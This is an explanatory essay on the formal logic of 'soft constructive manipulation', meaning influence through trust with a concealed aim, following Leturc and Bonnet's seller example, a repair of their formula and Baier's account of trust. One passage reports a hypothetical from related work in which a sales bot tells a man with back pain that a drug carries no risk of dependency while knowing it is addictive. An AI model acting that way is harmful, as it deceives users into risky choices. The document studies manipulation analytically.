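# Soft constructive manipulation: influence through trust with a concealed aim

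## What the term means and what has to be judged

Soft constructive manipulation means getting someone to do something while making sure that they do not know this was the plan. The name comes from formal logic. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, introduced it for one of several patterns of manipulation that they wanted to write down in exact symbols. (BIAT is short for "bringing it about that", the logicians' phrase for acting so that something becomes the case.)

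Leturc and Bonnet's worked example is a sale on an e-commerce website. The seller tells a customer that she can trust him on the quality of the product, that she will not find a better one anywhere else, and that she can check the information herself. She trusts him and buys the product. The seller could have more than one reason for saying these things. In the case that interests Leturc and Bonnet most, he built her trust to get her to buy and made sure she would not know he was doing this.

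It is often hard to tell whether a real case is soft constructive manipulation. Doctors, colleagues and friends also build trust, and they usually want something from the people who trust them. If all of that were manipulation, the word would be useless, so the judgment depends largely on exactly what the definition requires.

### The definition in plain words

Leturc and Bonnet say that one agent manipulates another if and only if the first deliberately instrumentalizes the second and makes sure to conceal it. The agents may be people or computer programs. Leturc and Bonnet call them the manipulator and the victim, but "target" is more neutral than "victim" because it doesn't imply that anyone was harmed.

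To instrumentalize something is to use it as a means to an end. Leturc and Bonnet narrow this to the use of another agent's actions. For example, a seller wants to complete a sale and uses the customer's own act of buying to do it.

An agent brings about an effect "deliberately" only if he intends it and knows he is bringing it about, so side effects do not count. Leturc and Bonnet give the example of a driver who crashes a car on purpose to collect the insurance, and a person dies in the crash. The driver did not deliberately kill that person, even though his deliberate crash led to the death. By the same reasoning, a seller who is pleasant by temperament, and who sells more because of it, has not deliberately used anybody's trust.

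The concealment must also be deliberate. A seller is not a manipulator just because a customer never wonders about his motives; he must have caused her ignorance. Any customer can guess that a seller wants a sale, but the seller in the example hides his strategy of using reassurance and friendliness to get it.

Leturc and Bonnet put this definition together from four earlier works, including Sapir Handelman's book *Thought Manipulation* (2009). They also draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote in 1980 that manipulation happens invisibly. Goodin also held that manipulation makes people act against their "putative will", meaning roughly what one would take them to want, but Leturc and Bonnet's definition doesn't require this. Nor does it require lies or harm. A seller who deliberately uses a customer and makes sure to hide it has manipulated her, even if everything he says is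 true and the product is excellent and delights her for years. Leturc and Bonnet's longer journal article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), keeps the definition almost word for word.

### Where "soft" and "constructive" come from

Readers new to the term are likely to misunderstand both adjectives. "Soft" here does not mean that the manipulation is gentle, and "constructive" does not mean that it does some good.

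A manipulation is constructive when the manipulator gets the target to do something, and destructive when he prevents the target from doing something. A swindler who talks a pensioner into wiring away her savings manipulates constructively. A host who secretly hides a drunk guest's car keys so that the guest gives up on driving home manipulates destructively, though most people would thank him. Leturc and Bonnet's example of destructive manipulation is a hacker who cuts one machine off from the rest of a network while making sure it doesn't detect the attack.

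The same pair of words has a settled use in the theory of elections, where manipulation means voting strategically. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) defines constructive manipulation as making a preferred candidate win and destructive manipulation as preventing a disliked candidate from winning. "Constructive" is not a term of praise in that field. An earlier paper, *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, reported that destructive manipulation is much easier to compute for several voting rules. Leturc and Bonnet cite work on voting but do not say that they borrowed the term from it.

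"Soft" concerns the target's state of mind. In strong manipulation, the manipulator brings the target to do something deliberately, while soft manipulation also covers cases where the target does it without meaning to. For example, a shopper who clicks to pay may also enrol in a subscription she never noticed. She brought about the enrolment, but not deliberately, so a company that arranged this and hid it from her has manipulated her softly and not strongly. Soft manipulation also includes deliberate acts. The customer in the main example fully intends to buy the product, and Leturc and Bonnet still classify her case as soft constructive manipulation. The term does not describe how hard the manipulator pushed or how much the target lost.

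Trust appears in neither the definition nor the formula that Leturc and Bonnet derive from it. They say that manipulation can take many forms, such as lies, rumours and emotional blackmail, and that the result matters, not the particular action. Their other example of soft constructive manipulation, an advertiser who uses subliminal images, involves no trust. The seller who builds trust is therefore one instance of a wider pattern. His case deserves separate study because trust-building is so ordinary, and because honest trust-building can look the same from outside.

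### Four cases

Four characters are enough to test most claims about manipulation through trust.

The concealing seller described above earns the customer's trust in order to sell to her, and he keeps that purpose from her.

The sincere seller says the same words on the same website. He tells the customer that she can trust him because it is true, and he invites her to check because he thinks buyers should. He is glad of the sale, but he is not using her trust to get it. Leturc and Bonnet include him in their model as a separate possibility, in which the customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller did not deliberately influence her to buy. They also assume that the customer cannot tell the two sellers apart. The concealment in the model depends on this assumption, which is realistic enough to cause trouble for anyone judging a case from outside.

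The open seller is as friendly as the concealing one and wants the sale just as much. The only difference is that he tells the customer, "I'm being nice to you because I'd like you to buy this." He is like Leturc and Bonnet's ordinary advertiser, who sets out to make people buy and does not hide it. They call that influence rather than manipulation.

In another of Leturc and Bonnet's examples, a robber points a gun at someone to get his wallet. Like a seller, the robber uses another person's action as a means to an end, but he has no wish to hide this, because the threat works only if the victim knows about it.

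The phrase "you are free to" might help give a manipulative seller away. Leturc and Bonnet remark that it can belong to a manipulation technique, and psychologists have studied its effect. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had confederates ask people for money, sometimes telling them they were free to accept or refuse. Only 10% of people gave money after the plain request, compared with 47.5% when the words were added, and the average gift was also larger. *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, a later meta-analysis of 52 experiments with 19,528 participants, estimated a smaller effect of a little under half a standard deviation (g = 0.44), which was stronger when people met face to face. Only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, so even this estimate needs some caution.

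If the phrase does work, it also works for a sincere seller, who may never have heard of the research and says it because it is true. The experiments measured the phrase's effect on listeners, so they cannot show why a particular speaker chose it.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Leturc and Bonnet take over from Handelman the view that manipulation is "not exactly coercion, not precisely persuasion, and not entirely similar to deception". In their usage each of the three has a short meaning:

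- Persuasion is deliberately making another agent believe something.
- Deception is making another agent believe something while hiding something connected with that belief, such as the fact that one believes the opposite.
- Coercion is influencing another agent by pressure, without hiding it.

Leturc and Bonnet use "persuasion" to mean any deliberate change of belief, whether by good arguments or bad ones. This differs from the word's usual meaning in both psychology and philosophy. According to Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, psychologists treat it as a synonym for influence, while philosophers tend to reserve it for reasoned argument.

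These categories also overlap with manipulation in practice. The concealing seller persuades, since he makes the customer believe that his product is good, and he may or may not deceive her about it. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021), which Bonnet and Leturc wrote later with Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor, describes a seller who does deceive. A bot sells a man with back pain a drug that it describes as free of any risk of dependency, although it has information that the drug is addictive. The bot hides a fact about the drug, whereas the concealing seller hides what he is doing to the customer, and his product may be exactly as he describes it.

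### Is it manipulation, and was it wrong?

Calling someone manipulative is usually an accusation, so it is easy to confuse describing their behavior with condemning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) separates two questions. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong.

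One of the entry's cases shows why it helps to define manipulation without making it wrong by definition. An interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb. That looks like manipulation, and it also looks justified. Anyone who defined manipulation as wrong would have to deny one or the other. The entry quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who argues for keeping words like "manipulation" free of built-in condemnation, so that we can use them to name facts that then serve as reasons for condemning or approving. Leturc and Bonnet's definition contains no such condemnation, although their paper opens with a discussion of selfish, dishonest and malicious agents.

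The answers still constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says few would accept this conclusion. It would rule out dressing up for a job interview, for example.

Leturc and Bonnet's answer to the identification question is also contested. The encyclopedia entry lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, beginning with charming someone into wanting to please you, which is close to what the concealing seller does. But the list also includes nagging and guilt trips, and a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding the aim. If nagging is manipulation, concealment isn't essential to all manipulation. This is a problem for the definition as a general theory, but less so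 for someone judging a case of trust-building with a hidden aim, who only needs an accurate account of that pattern.

Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* questions whether the label matters, since a person who wants to know whether yesterday's misleading email was acceptable may be able to describe and assess it without deciding whether it counts as manipulation or deception. This is a fair point about the word, but the elements of the definition are harder to do without, because anyone complaining about the concealing seller has to say what he was after and what he hid, whatever they call it.

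### The judgements, in order

Assessing a particular case requires six judgements. Their order matters mainly because it is hard to weigh evidence of a hidden aim before knowing what the aim is and whom it is hidden from.

1. State the case. Who influenced whom, what did the target do, and what result was the other after? "He was too nice to her" leaves out both the action and the result.
2. Check that trust moved the target. A customer who bought because the price was the lowest on the site would have bought from a stranger, and the seller's charm did nothing.
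3. Find what the manipulator concealed and whether the plan needed it. It helps to ask whether the customer would still have trusted him and bought if she had known what he was doing.
4. Rule out the alternatives. The robber coerces, the open seller merely influences, and a seller who lies about the goods may be guilty of plain deception.
5. Weigh the evidence that the aim was really there. The concealing seller and the sincere one can use identical words, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in their conduct.
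6. Judge whether it was wrong, and how seriously. The host with the car keys and the swindler both hid what they were doing, and nobody would judge them alike.

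## Stating the case precisely in logic

"He was nice to her so that she'd buy, and he never let on" leaves open whether he meant her to buy or only to like him, and whether he hid a plan or had none to hide. Leturc and Bonnet built a logic for manipulation called KBE, after its letters for knowledge, belief and the effects of actions. Anyone describing the case in KBE has to settle both points, because each one goes into a different part of a formula.

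The exercise also reveals a flaw in the paper's formula. In the paper's own example, the formula is true of the sincere seller as well as the one who conceals an aim. The repair is short, but understanding why it works requires some of the formal logic.

### Worlds, knowledge and belief

A possible world is one complete way that things might turn out. Leturc and Bonnet use four of them for the sale:

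- w: the seller builds trust to get the customer to buy, and she buys. This is the concealing seller.
- v: the customer trusts the seller and buys, but he did not deliberately influence her to buy. This is the sincere seller.
- u: the customer buys without trusting the seller on quality, and she knows that he intended to make her buy.
- a: the customer neither trusts the seller nor buys.

The seller is agent i and the customer is agent j. Statement p is "j trusts i on product quality" and statement q is "j buys the product". Logicians represent a statement by the set of worlds where it is true, so p is {w, v} and q is {w, u, v}.

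For any statement φ, K_j φ means that j knows φ. It is true when φ holds in every world that j cannot rule out. At w the customer cannot rule out v, because the two sellers say the same words. She knows that she is buying, because that is true in both worlds, but she does not know whether the seller is manipulating her.

The belief operator B works the same way, except that the worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs may not include the real one, so beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. In KBE, agents believe everything they know, and they always know what they believe and what they don't.

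Agents in this logic do not always know what they don't know. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, the 2022 journal version, explains in a note that the logic should fit human reasoning too, and that nobody is aware of everything they don't know.

### Effects and deliberate effects

KBE has two operators for action. E_i φ means that i's actions lead to φ, whether or not i intended it, and E^d_i φ means that i deliberately brings about φ.

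The plain E comes from a tradition called STIT, for "seeing to it that". It works like knowledge, in that E_i φ is true if φ holds in every world compatible with what i does. The customer's actions determine that she buys, but not which of the three buying worlds she is in, so for her w, u and v form one group and world a is in a group by itself.

The deliberate E^d comes from the BIAT tradition. For each world, the model contains a list of the results that an agent deliberately brings about there, with each result written as a set of worlds. E^d_i φ is true at a world only if the set of worlds where φ is true is on i's list for that world. The match must be exact, so a slightly larger or smaller set doesn't count.

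*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) gives the basic rules of BIAT. Nobody brings about a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't". Whatever someone brings about is true. And if two statements are logically equivalent, bringing about one is bringing about the other. Leturc and Bonnet's E^d obeys all of these. (Readers who go on to the BIAT literature should know that it uses a plain E for bringing something about, where Leturc and Bonnet write E^d.)

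### Why side effects have to stay out

The driver who crashes on purpose for the insurance money shows why one action operator isn't enough. Leturc and Bonnet compared their approach with an earlier STIT logic of social influence by Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor. In that logic, an agent does something deliberately if he sees to it and it was not going to happen anyway. The crash meets this condition, but so does the death that follows from it, so the driver would count as having deliberately killed someone.

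A model with three worlds shows how E^d avoids this. In world 1 the car crashes and a person dies, in world 2 the car crashes and nobody dies, and in world 3 there is no crash. "The car crashes" is the set {1, 2}, and "a person dies" is the set {1}. World 1 is the actual world, and the driver's list in that world contains {1, 2} but not {1}. The crash is therefore a deliberate effect, while the death is an effect but not a deliberate one.

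If the model left out world 2, both statements would be the set {1}, and the crash could not go on the driver's list without the death. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) states the general rule for BIAT that an agent who brings about one proposition brings about all equivalent ones. So E^d excludes a side effect only if the model includes a world where the intended effect happens without it. The problem with the sincere seller arises from this requirement.

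The exact match also means that deliberately bringing about a whole doesn't imply deliberately bringing about each of its parts. For example, Leturc and Bonnet hold that someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and deliberately eat the hazelnuts as separate achievements.

They also have a technical reason for this. Suppose deliberate wholes did break up into their parts, and take any set S on an agent's list and any larger set T that contains it. The overlap of S and T is S, so S is the whole "S and T", and T would have to be on the list as a part. Since T can be the set of all worlds, the agent would be deliberately making tautologies true.

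The reverse does hold. If an agent deliberately brings about two things, he deliberately brings about both together.

Leturc and Bonnet also require that an agent always know what he is deliberately bringing about and what he is not. KBE therefore cannot represent a seller who tries to influence a customer without admitting it to himself, though many people would call him manipulative. In KBE, either he knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy, or he is not deliberately doing so.

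### The formula

Two conditions express the definition of manipulation directly, and Leturc and Bonnet set them out in a table before combining them. Applied to the sale, the instrumentalization is

E^d_i E_j q

or in words, the seller deliberately brings it about that the customer's actions lead to her buying. The concealment is

E^d_i ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q

which is easiest to read from the right. There is something the seller is deliberately doing, namely getting her to buy (E^d_i E_j q). She doesn't know that he is doing it (¬K_j). And he deliberately brings about her not knowing (the E^d_i at the front).

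The instrumentalization condition alone implies a theorem that Leturc and Bonnet name after a legal maxim, "he who acts through another does the act himself". If i deliberately brings j to do something, the result is an effect of i's own actions. This follows because a deliberate effect is an effect, and whatever j's actions lead to is true. Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator shares responsibility for illegal acts that he gets someone else to commit. The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it shows only that the act is an effect of what the manipulator did. Side effects are effects too, and responsibility usually depends on more than that. The theorem also has nothing to do with secrecy, since it applies equally to someone who openly asks a friend to break a window.

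The official definition of soft constructive manipulation with epistemic concealment merges the two conditions into one plan:

E^d_i(E_j q ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q ∧ ψ), for at least one ψ in Σ

The symbol ∧ means "and". Σ is a fixed, finite set of formulas, and ψ is any one of them. The formula includes ψ because E^d requires an exact match. A seller's plan might include more than the sale and the secrecy, such as a good review afterwards. The set for "she buys and doesn't know" would then not be on his list by itself, but adding ψ lets the formula match the larger plan. If the plan includes nothing more, ψ can be a tautology, which adds nothing.

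Σ represents everything the agents can reason about. Leturc and Bonnet sensibly conclude that one can show that manipulation occurred, but that a finding that it did not occur depends on how complete Σ is. The manipulator may have had something in mind that Σ leaves out.

Doxastic concealment, from the Greek word for belief, replaces K with B:

E^d_i(E_j q ∧ ¬B_j E^d_i E_j q ∧ ψ), for at least one ψ in Σ

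Here the seller makes sure that the customer doesn't even believe he is getting her to buy.

### Working through the sale

The table shows what each world contributes. The middle column lists the worlds the customer cannot rule out, and the last column lists the seller's deliberate effects.

| World | Customer cannot rule out | Seller deliberately brings about |
|---|---|---|
| w (concealing seller) | {w, v} | {w, u, v}, {w, v}, {w, v, a}, {w, u, a}, {w, u}, {w, a}, {w} |
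| v (sincere seller) | {w, v} | {v}, {w, v} |
| u (openly intended sale) | {u} | {u}, {w, u, v} |
| a (no sale) | {a} | {w, a} |

Only four of the seven sets on the concealing seller's list are separate aims. The set {w, v} is the customer's trust, {w, u, v} is her buying, and {w, v, a} is her not knowing that he is getting her to buy. The fourth, {w, u, a}, is his strategy, which Leturc and Bonnet write as "if he deliberately earns her trust, he deliberately gets her to buy". The other three sets are overlaps of these four and must be listed because deliberate effects combine.

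The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The customer's actions lead to her buying (E_j q) in w, u and v.
2. The set {w, u, v} is on the seller's list at w and at u, and nowhere else. So the seller deliberately gets her to buy (E^d_i E_j q) in w and u.
3. She knows this only at u. At w she can't rule out v, where it is false. So the worlds where she does not know it are w, v and a.
4. "She buys and does not know that he is getting her to" is the overlap of {w, u, v} and {w, v, a}, which is {w, v}. That set is on the seller's list at w.

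The formula is therefore true at w when ψ is a tautology. Leturc and Bonnet reach the same result slightly less directly, through trust. They also show that both separate conditions hold at w, since {w, u, v} and {w, v, a} are each on the list.

The manipulation formula is false at u. The seller's list there contains {u} and {w, u, v}, and no choice of ψ turns {w, v} into either set. The customer knows what the seller is doing, and Leturc and Bonnet's formula for coercion is true there instead. The manipulation formula is also false at a, where nobody buys anything.

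In the paper's model the customer believes exactly what she knows, so the epistemic and doxastic versions agree. They give different results once she has a suspicion. Suppose that at both w and v she believes she is dealing with the concealing seller, although she still can't rule out the sincere one. This changes only her belief set at w and v, which becomes {w}, and the logic's rules allow it. If she is in fact at w, her suspicion is right, and she believes but does not know that he is getting her to buy.

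The epistemic formula is still true at w, because her knowledge hasn't changed. The doxastic formula is false, because she believes in the plan in all three worlds where she buys, so nobody can deliberately bring it about that she buys without believing in it. Concealment from belief is a stronger condition than concealment from knowledge, because whatever she knows she also believes. Keeping her from believing something therefore keeps her from knowing it, but not the other way round.

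The choice between the versions matters when judging a case where the target says "I had a feeling about him all along". That clears the seller only on the doxastic version, and only if the feeling amounted to belief. A customer who merely thinks it possible that he has a plan neither knows nor believes that he has one, so both formulas can be true of her case.

### Soft and strong

Leturc and Bonnet present w as a case of soft manipulation, but the formula for strong manipulation is also true there. That formula replaces E_j q (her actions lead to a purchase) with E^d_j q (she deliberately buys). In this model, she buys deliberately in all three worlds where she buys, so the two statements are true in the same worlds and every step of the derivation still holds.

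This is the intended result, since the soft kind was meant to include the strong kind. The symbols don't quite guarantee it in general. E^d_j q implies E_j q, but because E^d needs an exact match, a manipulator's list could include her deliberate purchase but not her purchase. That would be a strange plan, and a judge can ignore the possibility. If the target acted deliberately, "strong" is the more informative label, though "soft" is still true.

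Only the soft formula can apply to the shopper who unknowingly enrols in a subscription, because the enrolment is not on her list of deliberate effects.

### The formula is also true of the sincere seller

Leturc and Bonnet check their formula at w. It should be false at v, which they describe as the world where the seller does not deliberately influence the customer to buy. But in step 4, the set for "she buys and does not know that he is getting her to" was {w, v}, which is also on the sincere seller's list. Under the paper's own sets, the formula is therefore true at v and wrongly classifies the sincere seller as a manipulator.

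{w, v} is presumably on his list because it is the set for p, "the customer trusts the seller", and an honest seller may well earn trust on purpose. But in this model, she trusts him in exactly the worlds where she buys without knowing of a plan. Since E^d depends only on the set, deliberately earning her trust is the same as deliberately getting her to buy unawares, just as the crash and the death would be indistinguishable without world 2.

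The obvious defence is that the model is too small. Leturc and Bonnet say in a footnote that they left out some scenarios to keep the example readable, including one where the customer trusts the seller but doesn't buy. Adding that scenario as a fifth world, t, makes trust the set {w, v, t}, while buying unawares is still {w, v}. If {w, v, t} then replaces {w, v} on the sincere seller's list, he can earn the customer's trust on purpose without thereby intending that she buy unawares.

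That is not enough, because the sincere seller's list also contains {v}. Let ψ be the statement "the seller does not deliberately get her to buy", or ¬E^d_i E_j q. We can use this ψ because Σ contains E^d_i E_j q as part of a longer formula, and also contains the negation of everything in it. ψ is true at v, a and t. The only one of these in {w, v} is v, so the intersection is {v}, which is on his list, and the formula is again true of him.

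In the plan that makes him a manipulator, she buys, she does not know that he is deliberately getting her to buy, and he is not deliberately getting her to buy. The second part is true only because the third is, since she can't know that he is deliberately getting her to buy if he isn't.

Removing {v} from his list too would make the formula false at v, but {v} is a legitimate aim. It is the honest sale, in which she trusts him and buys, and nobody is manipulating her. A seller might well aim at exactly that, and a definition that counts this as manipulation is wrong. The modeller should not have to remove honest aims from the list to keep the definition from misclassifying them.

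### The repair

The formula fails because it merges the two conditions. In Leturc and Bonnet's verbal definition, the manipulator deliberately instrumentalizes the victim and makes sure to conceal it. The merged formula mentions the instrumentalizing only as something the customer doesn't know about, and a person can fail to know about something that isn't there. We can't infer it from the plan as a whole either, because doing something deliberately doesn't imply doing each part of it deliberately. That rule is sensible in the hazelnut cake example, but here it means the formula no longer requires the manipulator to instrumentalize the victim deliberately.

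So the repair is to ask for it separately:

E^d_i E_j q, and also E^d_i(E_j q ∧ ¬K_j E^d_i E_j q ∧ ψ) for at least one ψ in Σ

The added condition, worked out in step 2, is true at w and u and false at v and a. The original formula is true at w and v. Only w satisfies both, which is the result the example was meant to give. The awkward choice of ψ also no longer causes a problem. Whatever an agent brings about is true, so a plan that includes "he is not deliberately getting her to buy" cannot occur in a world where he is doing so.

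The two conditions in Leturc and Bonnet's table would also work as a definition if kept separate. They too are true together only at w, and they imply the merged formula. Leturc and Bonnet prove both conditions about the concealing seller on the way to the merged formula, so their proof already contains a better definition than the merged formula.

The repair correctly excludes someone who brings about the sale and its secrecy only as a whole, without bringing about the sale taken alone. If the sale is not a deliberate effect of his, then E^d_i E_j q is false and he has nothing of the relevant kind to hide.

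The strong formula has the same flaw at v for the same reason, and it needs the same repair, with E^d_j q in place of E_j q. The formulas for destructive manipulation also merge the two conditions, so they need the repair too.

The 2022 journal version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, changes the verbal definition slightly. The manipulator now makes sure to conceal "that effect", meaning his deliberate effect of instrumentalizing the other agent, whereas in the 2020 paper he conceals "that instrumentalization". If anything, the new wording supports the repair, because the effect has to exist before he can conceal it. The notes to the journal version repeat two of the 2020 calculations, including the result that the customer's ignorance covers a but not u. They don't address what is on the sincere seller's list, so they neither correct the flaw nor show that it survived.

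In practice, the repair means that a judge has to establish that the seller aimed to get the customer to buy before asking whether he hid that aim. A customer who trusts the seller, buys and knows of no plan could be dealing with either a sincere seller or one who is concealing his aim.

### No before and after

*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* calls the absence of time a major criticism of BIAT, and KBE's worlds don't include time either. The customer's trust and her purchase are both true at w, so the model can't represent her change from wary to trusting.

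This is a serious loss for trust-building, which takes time and in which the order of events matters. A seller might deal honestly with a customer for a year before realizing that she will buy anything he recommends. He did not earn her trust in order to exploit it, though he may exploit it from now on. Another seller might have planned to exploit the customer's trust from the first day. KBE can describe either seller at the moment of the sale, but it cannot express the difference between them.

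The strategy on the concealing seller's list, "If he deliberately earns her trust, he deliberately gets her to buy," does not fill the gap. Its "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false, so the strategy doesn't state that her trust is a means to the sale. It is true at u and a only because the seller doesn't deliberately earn her trust there, and it excludes only v. The model therefore represents that the concealing seller intended both her trust and her purchase, but not that her trust led her to buy.

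### Not knowing and never having thought of it

Leturc and Bonnet treat concealment as a lack of knowledge. They considered treating it as a lack of awareness but left that for later work. A customer who wonders about the seller's motives but can't tell what they are lacks only knowledge, while a customer who never thinks about them also lacks awareness. Neither knows of the plan, so KBE does not distinguish between them.

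The customer in the model is the first kind. In both of the worlds she can't rule out, she doesn't know whether he is deliberately getting her to buy, so she knows that she doesn't know. She understands that he may be, and she buys anyway. This describes an experienced shopper well, but it is a poor description of the people we worry about most, such as a lonely pensioner who would be hurt by the suggestion that a new friend was manipulating her. A manipulator who keeps the question from coming up has arguably hidden his plan better than one who leaves it open.

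KBE also makes its agents ideal reasoners, who know every tautology and never hold contradictory beliefs. One theorem, which Leturc and Bonnet call "concealing contrary beliefs", depends on this. If the seller deliberately makes the customer believe that the product is the best available, his actions also lead to her not believing that anybody else knows otherwise. This reflects only her consistency, not a cover-up as the name suggests. If she believed that a reviewer knew better, she would have to believe that the product wasn't the best. A real customer might trust the seller, partly trust the reviewer and not notice the conflict.

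### Putting time back in

The 2021 theory by Bonnet, Leturc, Lorini and Sartor adds the missing sequence. Each world now has a history, an endless series of steps at which every agent acts, and the operator X means "at the next step". The theory also gives agents preferences by making every history good, bad or neutral for each of them. An optimistic agent chooses an action whose best outcome, as far as she believes, is at least as good as that of any alternative, while a pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes.

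When an action occurs, it eliminates the worlds in which it doesn't happen, and this can change what an agent believes. If it eliminates every world she had thought plausible, she treats all the remaining ones as plausible. This models severe surprise crudely, but KBE has no equivalent.

In this theory, to influence another agent is to knowingly see to it that at the next step she will do something if she is rational. To persuade her is to knowingly see to it that at the next step she believes something. Bonnet and colleagues prove that i influences j to take an action if i persuades her that it may turn out well for her and that none of her other options will, and if i also knows that she will be able to take it and will choose as an optimist does.

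Applied to the seller, this formula separates the steps that the four-world model combines. The seller speaks, the buyer comes to believe that buying will turn out well and that nothing else will, and so she buys. But the second step is a belief about outcomes, not trust in a person. The formula would look the same if she had got that belief from a consumer magazine.

In this theory, an agent can influence someone by changing their beliefs or their options. Bonnet and colleagues call changing the options regimentation. In their story of the man with back pain, his wife Ann hides the pills that the bot persuaded him to take. Doing nothing is then his only option, so it is automatically the rational choice. Ann's act therefore counts as influence, just as the bot's persuasion does.

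The theory adds a sequence but loses two things that KBE had. First, influence and persuasion no longer require concealment, so a seller who hides his aim and one who is open about it count as doing the same thing. Second, the theory returns to the STIT account of deliberate action, adding only that the agent must know what he is bringing about. The driver who had no idea that anyone would die no longer counts as having brought about the death deliberately, but a driver who foresaw the death and did not want it still does. Likewise, a naturally pleasant seller who has noticed that his manner sells counts as influencing buyers deliberately. The theory is therefore worse than KBE at separating a hidden aim from a known side effect.

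Beliefs in the 2021 theory are also all or nothing, so it can represent a customer starting to trust a seller but not trusting him a little more each week. Bonnet and colleagues list degrees of belief as future work.

Brännström, Dignum and Nieves (2023) model the slow approach directly, in dialogues where one party wants information that it believes the other is unwilling to share. The seeker puts off its real topic and first raises others that make the respondent more willing, until the respondent seems ready to discuss the one that matters. Each topic has a score for the respondent's willingness. A patient salesman does something similar, although here the aim becomes open once the seeker asks the question. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, model manipulation itself, with belief change, concealment and intent as its three conditions.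 Their framework traces how beliefs shift during a conversation and uses the trace to explain the manipulation. The 2020 definition doesn't require belief change. Requiring it would exclude a shopper enrolled by a hidden tick-box if her beliefs never changed, but it is a natural condition for trust-building.

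## Checking that trust or goodwill moved the target

A customer who trusts a seller may buy from him for some other reason, such as that he has the only spare part in town that fits her dishwasher. Leturc and Bonnet's logic leaves out the causal link between her trust and her purchase, so anyone judging a real case has to establish it separately. To do that, it helps to know first how trust affects the person who has it.

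### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophical work on trust starts from Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which asks how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on the shop and on other people's fear of the guards, but they no longer trust. In Baier's account, trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you, and not only on their habits, fear or self-interest.

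Trust differs from mere reliance in that someone we trust can let us down or betray us. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been keeping time for their sake.

Most purchases involve both reliance and trust. Baier notes that we can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him not to want his customers harmed. An online customer relies on the refund policy and the card company while trusting the seller. If the refund policy alone would have been enough for her to buy, the seller's friendliness may not have influenced her decision.

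Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Some readers misunderstood "accepted", and Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that she did not mean that the truster chooses to be vulnerable or has to picture being betrayed. So a target who says "I never decided to trust him, it just didn't occur to me to worry" describes ordinary trust.

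Philosophers have since pointed out that relying on someone's goodwill isn't always trusting them. A confidence trickster, for example, relies on his victims' kindness but doesn't trust them. In Baier's fuller account, one person trusts another with something she cares about and gives the other some freedom to decide how to look after it. The trickster hopes to get something out of his victim, but he hasn't left anything of his in her care.

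### What a trusting person does differently

If the customer has come to trust the seller, her behavior changes in several ways, each of which can lead her to buy something she would not otherwise have bought.

A customer who trusts a seller takes risks with him that she would not take with a stranger. She pays in advance, or accepts a sale without refunds, because she doesn't expect him to take advantage of her. A customer who only relied on him would want some protection in case he let her down.

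A target who trusts the influencer also checks less. *Trust* (Baier, 1991), a pair of lectures, describes trust as an alternative to vigilance. Less checking can let a false claim through, but an unchecked true claim can influence her just as much. For example, "You will not find a better product anywhere else" might be accurate, but ten minutes of comparing would have shown her that a product at half the price does everything she needs.

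Then she gives him discretion by asking which model she should get, rather than whether the large one has a longer guarantee. As Baier says, we have to give surgeons and plumbers discretion because we can't tell them exactly how to put things right. This exposes us to a particular kind of harm, because someone who misuses discretion can pretend the result came from an honest judgement. A seller who picks the most expensive of three good models has said nothing false, and if she complains, he can say he thought it would suit her.

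Finally, she waits before judging the result. Baier writes that to trust is "to delay the accounting for a while". If the product disappoints her in the first week, she assumes that he had his reasons, and she may buy from him again before working out whether the first purchase was good.

The discretion that comes with trust has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. However kind her intentions, nobody had left the decoration to her. The customer in Leturc and Bonnet's example trusts the seller on product quality, a narrow matter. If she also lets him decide how much she should spend, she is trusting him on a question where she may have no grounds to do so. It helps to ask which decision the trust affected, because it may not be the one the target first mentions.

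A person can also hand over a decision without believing in anyone's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of tactics includes making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's advice, which it identifies as gaslighting. From outside this looks much like trust, since she stops checking and does as he suggests. But she complies because she has lost confidence in herself, so a judge who attributes her compliance to the influencer's charm has misdescribed the case.

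Baier doubts that the seller's words, "You can trust me", can do much by themselves, because adults can't trust at will. The words reassure a customer who already trusts him, but one who doesn't should reply that he hasn't yet given her any cause. In the 1991 lectures, Baier calls "Trust me!" a danger signal, because healthy trust rarely needs announcing. If the customer did trust this seller, the cause was probably something else, such as an earlier purchase that went well or a long and patient exchange of messages. A judge who can't find anything of the kind should wonder whether she trusted him at all.

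### Believing him, liking him and owing him

Friendliness can lead to a purchase in at least three ways. The customer may believe what the seller tells her, she may want to please him because she likes him, or she may feel that she owes him something. She is relying on the seller's goodwill only in the first case, while the other two depend on her goodwill toward him.

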